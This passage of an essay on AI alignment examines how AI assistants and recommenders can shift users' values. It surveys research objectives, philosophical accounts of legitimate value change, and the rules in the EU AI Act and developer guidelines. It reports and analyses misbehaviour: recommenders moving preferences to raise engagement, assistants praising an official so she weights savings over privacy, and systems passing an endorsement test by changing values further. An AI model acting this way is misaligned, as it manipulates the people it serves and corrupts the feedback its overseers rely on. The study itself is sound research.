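| Penalised, next choice | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised, planning ahead | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The planning recommender that was rewarded only for engagement scored highest when judged by users' current preferences, but about zero when judged by their initial ones. It had moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. Under the penalised planner, users' preferences stayed much closer to their initial and natural ones.

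The penalised recommenders have high totals partly because training rewarded them for the same three things that make up the total. The drop in engagement under the penalty is more informative. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

Developers can't look up real users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer preferences from 7,500 records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. They then used this model to train and score recommenders. It still ranked the penalised planner above the one trained only for engagement. But when both planners had learned from simulated users, it gave the engagement-only planner a total of 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. A developer who relied on the model would have picked the better planner without realising how bad the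 other one was.

The researchers designed the simulation so that recommenders would benefit from influencing users, and they note that this may not be true in real settings. Real users' preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, not just on what they expect a recommender to show them. The random recommender influenced users too, and their preferences drifted towards the region opposite the one that the other recommenders favoured. The drift that the paper calls natural is therefore the effect of seeing a random selection of the available content.

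### Taking away the reward for changing someone

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave the evaluator free to change but keep the system from gaining by it. They call a part of the world, such as a person's preferences, delicate if it is hard to write a reward function for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. The system may affect the delicate part, but it gets no reward for results it achieves through that part.

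Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point, because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary reinforcement learning system pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Their system instead evaluates its options as though the person would stay on the path whatever it did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the system takes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way, because it still responds to what has happened.

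The official's assistant could work like this. Before each reply, it would predict how she would score its future plans, using the weights she would have had after a default reply, such as a plain list of facts. A warm remark about careful use of public money might still shift her weights, but the shift would no longer raise the assistant's predicted best score from 6.4 to 7.0, so training would be less likely to favour warm remarks.

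Many of the other proposals are special cases of this approach. Current-reward-function optimisation and freezing a model of someone's preferences both fill in the delicate part of the world with a fixed state. The counterfactual method fills it in with what would have happened under a default policy.

A system with no incentive to change people's preferences can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommender where users became more interested in the topics they saw, and satisfied users came back more often. They treated preferences as delicate, but loyalty as something a recommender could fairly earn through good service. The method slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy and no effect on loyalty. But preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

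The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that a system is unlikely to damage it without aiming at it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. The Klan experiments give some reason for doubt, because a single news story changed how much viewers cared about public order, though such an effect may be brief. If the official's weights shifted by accident, the assistant would adapt to the new ones, just as the robot takes the short way once the person is in the river.

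The calculation is also difficult. To work out what a warm remark is worth apart from its effect on the official's weights, the developer has to know what would have happened if she had heard it but her weights had developed as though she hadn't. Over more than one step, no experiment can show this without further assumptions, because in any real conversation hearing the remark can also change her weights. The developer can calculate it in a simulation, but the result then depends on how well the simulation represents her.

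### Whether unaided change is a good standard

The natural-shifts objective and similar objectives use how a person would have developed without the system as the standard, but that development may not be good. Suppose the official would otherwise have spent the year listening to salespeople from the contractor in plan A. Her weights without the assistant would then be the ones the salespeople had given her, and an assistant that helped her resist the salespeople would count as interfering.

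The trainer example shows a drawback of this standard. Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so the objective that protects him from conspiracy theories also leaves her tired and inactive. Most of a therapist's or teacher's job is helping people improve beyond what they would have managed alone, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the natural-shifts and constrained objectives both sacrifice this kind of help.

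The standard also becomes harder to apply as more people use AI. Without this assistant, the official would probably use another one, which might praise cheap plans just as warmly. If so, neither assistant would count as influencing her when compared with the other, even if together they have changed the values of everyone in the office.

A developer could avoid this by imagining a world without any AI systems. While many people still don't use them, he can observe how those people's values develop. Once nearly everyone uses them, the few who don't are likely to be unusual in other ways, and they still have colleagues, friends and newspapers that AI has influenced. The developer could then only guess what the official's weights would be in a world without AI. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is hard to define in practice, and recommend more caution about influence where it is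 especially hard to define. This seems sensible, but it doesn't give the developer a set of weights to use.

### Freezing beliefs along with values

Many of these proposals fix or predict a whole cognitive state, including beliefs. Suppose the developer freezes the official's cognitive state while she is still wrong about the contractor's copies. In that state she prefers plan A, so the assistant would keep offering her A even after she had read the clause and changed her mind. Freezing her cognitive state protects her from manipulation, but it also makes the assistant keep acting on a mistake that a good explanation would have corrected.

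The constrained objective is even stricter. Pointing the lawyer to the clause on page 1,140 changes her beliefs, which are part of her cognitive state, so the objective would forbid it unless she would have found the clause anyway. A path-specific objective that treated her whole cognitive state as delicate would allow the assistant to mention the clause but would not reward any benefit that came from her understanding it, so an assistant trained this way would have little reason to explain anything.

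The obvious remedy is to hold only the values fixed and let the beliefs improve. Carroll and colleagues mention a version of this, in which the system scores every outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct. The official, with her original weights, would then correctly prefer B.

But this requires the developer to separate the evaluator's values from her beliefs, which he can't do from her ratings alone. After the conversation that shifted her weights, he flags a change in her values if he assumes she still believes the auditor's scores. But if he assumes she now believes cheap systems hold less data, her old weights explain her new scores exactly, and he flags no change.

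## Allowing values to change under conditions

A developer who doesn't want to freeze the official's weights needs a rule for which changes to accept. He could accept a result only if it looks good by both the old values and the new ones, so he never has to choose between them. Or he could judge the change by how it came about.

### Judging by tastes before and after

Economists had a similar problem with advertising. If an advertisement changes what people like, we could measure its benefit by their tastes before or after the change. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, found that the choice often doesn't matter, because firms advertise too much even when judged by the tastes that the advertising created.

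Their argument applies to advertising that raises the price. Suppose a monopolist sells 100 lamps for £10 each, and each lamp costs £5 to make. If it spends another £11.10 on advertising, it can sell 101 lamps for £10.10 each. Revenue rises by £20.10 and costs rise by £16.10, so the firm gains £4. But its customers pay 10p more for each of the 100 lamps they would have bought anyway, or £10 in total. Leaving aside the extra lamp, the firm and its customers are together £6 worse off.

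The change in tastes matters only for the extra lamp. It might be worth £9.97 to the buyer by the old tastes, a loss of 13p, and £10.13 by the new ones, a gain of 3p. The total loss is therefore £6.13 by the old tastes and £5.97 by the new ones. A profit-maximising firm keeps advertising until spending another pound would add nothing to its profit, and at that point its customers are still losing through the higher price.

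People with the new tastes also enjoy the first 100 lamps more, but Dixit and Norman don't count this as a benefit, because they use the same tastes to judge the situations before and after the advertising. By the later tastes, those lamps were already worth the higher amount before anyone saw the advertisement. Economists who count the extra enjoyment can conclude that there is too little advertising. But counting it is like adding up ratings given at different times, which rewarded an assistant for raising all of a person's ratings even when she would rather have been left alone.

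Shapiro (1980), in a comment also called *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that the argument fails when there is more than one consumer. Suppose Ann values a lamp at £12 and Ben values it at £9, so at a price of £10 only Ann buys one. An advertisement then lowers Ann's valuation to £10.50 and raises Ben's to £20. At a new price of £11, only Ben buys one. Sales haven't changed, but judged by tastes after the advertisement, the lamp has gone to someone who values it £9.50 more. Dixit and Norman missed gains of this kind because they assumed that the people who would value the goods most after the advertising already had them.

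The two standards nearly agree about the lamps because the change in tastes is small. A small change matters less for the official too, even when it reverses her choice. When her weight on savings rises from 0.54 to 0.56, she switches from plan B to plan A, but B is ahead by only 0.14 points under the old weights and A by only 0.04 under the new ones. She therefore loses little if she uses the wrong weights, whichever those are. But twenty steps of that size raise her weight on savings from 0.4 to 0.8. Choosing A over B then loses 1.4 points by her original weights and gains 2.2 by her latest ones.

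### Results that every set of values accepts

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that requires agreement even when the changes are large. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ in Θ

Here π₀ is the inaction policy, and EU_θ(π) is the total reward expected from policy π when every step is evaluated under cognitive state θ. The system may influence someone only if all of their possible selves would accept the result.

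Suppose the official would approve plan B without an assistant. An assistant that led her to approve A would improve the result from 4.8 to 7.0 by her new weights, but worsen it from 6.4 to 5.0 by her old ones, so the rule forbids this. If she would have approved A by herself, the rule would forbid leading her to B, because that would worsen the result by her new weights. When the two sets of weights rank A and B differently, the rule forbids the assistant from changing which plan she approves.

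The assistant can still help by finding a better plan. Suppose it could draft three more, and that she would otherwise approve B.

| Plan | Savings, privacy | Score by old weights | Score by new weights | Unambiguously desirable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 3 | 5.0 | 7.0 | No |
| B | 4, 8 | 6.4 | 4.8 | Yes, the same as inaction |
| D | 5, 8 | 6.8 | 5.6 | Yes |
| E | 6, 8 | 7.2 | 6.4 | Yes |
| F | 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | Yes |

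The rule permits D, although E is better by both sets of weights. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second condition and call the resulting objective ParetoUD. The system must choose an unambiguously desirable policy, and no other such policy may do better by one reward function without doing worse by another. This eliminates B and D but leaves E and F. The old weights favour E and the new ones favour F, and ParetoUD doesn't choose between them.

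Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They overstate this slightly when they write that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, but in the table it is equivalent to plan B, which E beats by both sets of weights. Their practical worry is still reasonable, since an assistant can't always find a plan like E. In the examples of Bob and Diana, inaction is the only policy that passes.

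The rule also becomes stricter as people become easier to influence. Carroll and colleagues require the person to agree in every cognitive state that some policy could produce, and the table includes only two such states. If an assistant could also bring the official's weight on savings below 0.25, plan F would fail, because she would then prefer B's extra point of privacy to F's three extra points of savings. If it could move her weights anywhere between 0 and 1, only plans at least as good as B on both features would pass. An extreme view she could hold only after intense persuasion would count as much as her current view.

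False beliefs can block a good result in the same way. If the official would have approved A because of her mistake about the contractor's copies, an assistant that corrected her and led her to B would fail the test, because the uncorrected official would object. Scoring the plans by the true facts would again require the developer to separate the official's values from her beliefs.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative. They suggest that if no useful action passes it, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. This advice is reasonable for Bob's system but harder to accept for a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

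### Whether the person directed the change

Bob and Diana have identical ratings, but they might have changed in different ways. Diana may have hired the trainer because she wanted someone to push her, while Bob may not have known that the system was influencing him. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly represent what a person thinks about being influenced, and suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one cognitive state to another.

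In the essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023), AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann argues that whether a change of values is legitimate depends on how it happened, just as a government's legitimacy can depend on how it came to power. This avoids having to judge the new values by the old ones or by themselves.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz, but watches many videos that a recommender system suggests and becomes obsessed with the music.

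Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate because he directed it himself and could have slowed it, stopped it or changed course at any time. The cult took most of this control away from Elsa, even if she first went there freely. Finley's case is mixed. Finley wasn't coerced, but the company chose the videos largely for its own profit, and they may have been hard to stop watching.

Daniel couldn't have justified his efforts by the value he later found in jazz, because he didn't yet appreciate it. Ammann borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's idea of proleptic reasons, which, like Daniel's, rest on a value the person only partly grasps. This idea helps explain how someone can rationally try to acquire a new value, which is hard to account for if only their present values count.

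Under this account, whether a change in the official's weights is acceptable depends on how it happens. If an assistant's warm remarks change them slowly, she doesn't notice and so can't stop it. Her month with the sharing app is closer to Finley's case, since she could have deleted the app but the idea came from the assistant. A developer can find out whether she knew what the assistant was doing and whether she had a real chance to stop, without first separating her new values from her new beliefs.

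But people don't direct most of the influences that form their values. One reply to Ammann points out that we often take on the values of a new social group, first as a kind of mask and then as our own, and that this seems acceptable. Children don't choose their upbringing either. Ammann calls the account a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education.

Another objection in that reply is that self-determination doesn't settle which self should decide. Suppose a man is offered $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes him more willing to take the next, so a series of free choices could turn him into someone he would now find horrifying. He could sign an agreement beforehand to restrict what his later self may do, but his later self might reject it, even though he had signed it knowingly.

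This is a serious difficulty for Ammann's account, because its two conditions can conflict. If the man can change course at any time, his later self can cancel the agreement. If the agreement binds him, he directed the process at the start but can't redirect it later. The woman who told her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food faces the same conflict. Ammann's account would need a further rule for such cases, perhaps that a commitment should expire or that the person who made it can cancel it only after a delay.

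Another critic argues that some changes may be acceptable even if nobody can stop them halfway, just as it might be safer to finish crossing a hanging bridge than to pause in the middle. The person being changed might endorse such a change both now and after learning much more. Ammann concedes that insisting on legitimacy means giving up some good changes, such as pressing a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful. Pressing it would normally be illegitimate because people couldn't direct or reverse the effect. Ammann is willing to give up such changes to avoid worse outcomes, and doubts that there is always a single better-informed self whose approval could determine whether a change is acceptable.

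### Blocking a change

Ammann also thinks that an AI system can do harm by preventing a legitimate change in values. A society that stopped people from exploring new pursuits would restrict their freedom to shape their own lives, even if their present wants were satisfied. Ammann draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they should act on their best current view while keeping the freedom to revise it.

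This gives a reason to object to lock-in even if the person never complains. It also applies to systems that do not try to preserve anyone's values. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of value collapse, in which a simple measure gradually displaces the richer value it was meant to represent. Students whose school reports only their grades may pay less attention to curiosity and wisdom, which grades capture poorly. They then become less likely to notice what the grades leave out.

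An AI system could strengthen this effect by applying the measure more thoroughly than a person would. Someone reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the official criteria omit something important. A system that ranks applicants by the existing criteria could reject that candidate before anyone can learn from the application.

Something similar could happen to the official if the assistant always summarised plans as two scores, one for savings and one for privacy. She might never ask whether people can correct mistakes in their records, although she would care if she thought of it. The developer's record of her weights would still look stable. Ammann doesn't oppose numerical measures, which make comparisons possible, but people who use them need some way to notice what the measures leave out. The developer could ask the official to describe what matters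 in each plan before she sees the scores.

### Endorsing the change afterwards

Another way to respect a person's judgment is to ask whether they stand by their new values. Sharma and colleagues used this test in their instructions for classifying conversations. If a user reflected on the assistant's view, took it in thoughtfully and felt that it authentically represented their values, the conversation counted as genuine moral learning, even if the user's position had changed.

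Kanwal and Tran give a more formal version, which they call reflective endorsement. The test takes everything that happened up to time *T*, written τ, and asks how dissatisfied the person is with it according to her preferences at that time:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Her dissatisfaction, D, is high if she thinks some readily available alternative would have been better. The developer will tolerate dissatisfaction up to ε. This rule would have protected Derek, who became a poet and then hated the life.

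However, a system can pass the test by changing the preferences that the evaluator will use to judge it. Suppose the assistant gets the official to approve plan A and moves her weight on savings only from 0.4 to 0.5. On reflection, she scores A at 5.5 and B at 6.0, so she regrets her approval and the assistant fails the test. If the assistant instead moves the weight to 0.8, she prefers A by 2.2 points and has nothing to regret, so the assistant passes even though it changed her values more.

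Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an assistant learns that it can satisfy Alice more by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up glad to eat unhealthy food without guilt and endorses what the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified. Her later satisfaction may be sincere, so asking her to reflect more carefully wouldn't necessarily reveal a problem.

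Kanwal and Tran therefore combine endorsement with other conditions. One requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences don't grow, which is close to the accuracy criterion. It doesn't cover moral disagreement, so it wouldn't rule out a shift in the official's weights. Another, called bounded influence, limits how far a person's preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline policy. If the limit were 0.1 and the official's weight on savings would otherwise have stayed at 0.4, the assistant could raise it only to 0.5, and she would still choose B.

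The limit would protect her less if she had started at 0.5, because a weight of 0.6 is enough to make her choose A. Kanwal and Tran also add up the gap across all steps and give the system a budget for the total. A lasting change uses up some of the budget every week, even if the change was good and the assistant has stopped influencing her. They accept that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, and that a good human tutor may be a better baseline in education.

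A defender of endorsement could reply that all our standards have causes. The official's original concern for privacy may have come from her parents or an early job, and it would be strange to ignore her approval of it for that reason. If having a cause were enough to discredit an endorsement, no endorsement would count. The defender could then require that the official not only be satisfied with her new weights but still endorse them after learning how she acquired them.

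This is the best reply, because liking the result doesn't commit her to liking the method. The developer could tell her that the assistant earned more when she approved cheap plans, that it praised her more warmly when she did, and that her weights changed over the same period. She might still think savings matter more than she used to believe, or she might be angry and want to reconsider. The developer could also ask her before the conversations start whether she would accept this kind of influence, as Daniel accepted the effects of listening to jazz without knowing whether he would come to love it.

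It would help to ask evaluators whether they endorse a change in their values after a delay and while the assistant is absent. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people's reported value priorities shifted after they talked to a language model that wasn't arguing for anything, but the shift had receded by the next task. A short delay might therefore expose an endorsement that lasts only while the conversation is fresh.

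A thorough enough influence could still defeat this version of the test. Elsa may know exactly how the cult changed her and be grateful for it, because the cult also taught her to admire its methods. Her earlier refusal would then be the only objection, and treating it as decisive could prevent good changes too. Disclosure seems most useful for catching an assistant that changes what someone cares about without changing what they think of manipulation. It also assumes that the developer knows how the assistant influenced the person, and he may not know this if he can observe only their conversations.

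### What current rules protect

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably weakens people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Changing someone's values is not in itself an offence under the article. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour harmfully.

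The official's case would meet one of these conditions, because she approved A and wouldn't have done so without the conversation. The others are less clear. She knew every relevant fact about the plans, so a court might find that she was able to make an informed decision. That would depend on whether "informed" requires only accurate beliefs or also a fair chance to weigh them. The harm to people in the city's records would also have to be significant. The Act protects decisions and behaviour, so it would cover a change in values only if that change led to a harmful decision in one of the ways it describes.

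Developers' own rules can be broader, because they don't need to define an offence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies mostly on the model's judgment because rules can't anticipate every case, though it acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. These limits apply to the method of influence, so they can cover changes in values as well as beliefs.

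These conditions would probably rule out praise designed to make the official care less about privacy. It is less clear whether they would rule out a single sincere reminder of her view that public money belongs to the taxpayers, which would be accurate and relevant but would favour plan A. The constitution also suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This test is similar to asking whether the official would still endorse the change if she knew how she had been influenced. The constitution aims for Claude to help people reflect in ways they would endorse and see more truly by their own lights, but this leaves open whether to use a person's old or new standards after their values change.

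The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidance on how its models should behave, prohibited models from steering users in pursuit of the model's own agenda. They listed selective emphasis, psychological manipulation and hiding relevant facts as forms of steering. An assistant that reminds the official about taxpayers but never about people who need help from the state is using selective emphasis. But the rule applied only if the model had an agenda. An assistant that praises cheap plans only because training rewarded such replies may have no agenda that anyone could identify, yet it would change the weight the official gives each group just as much.
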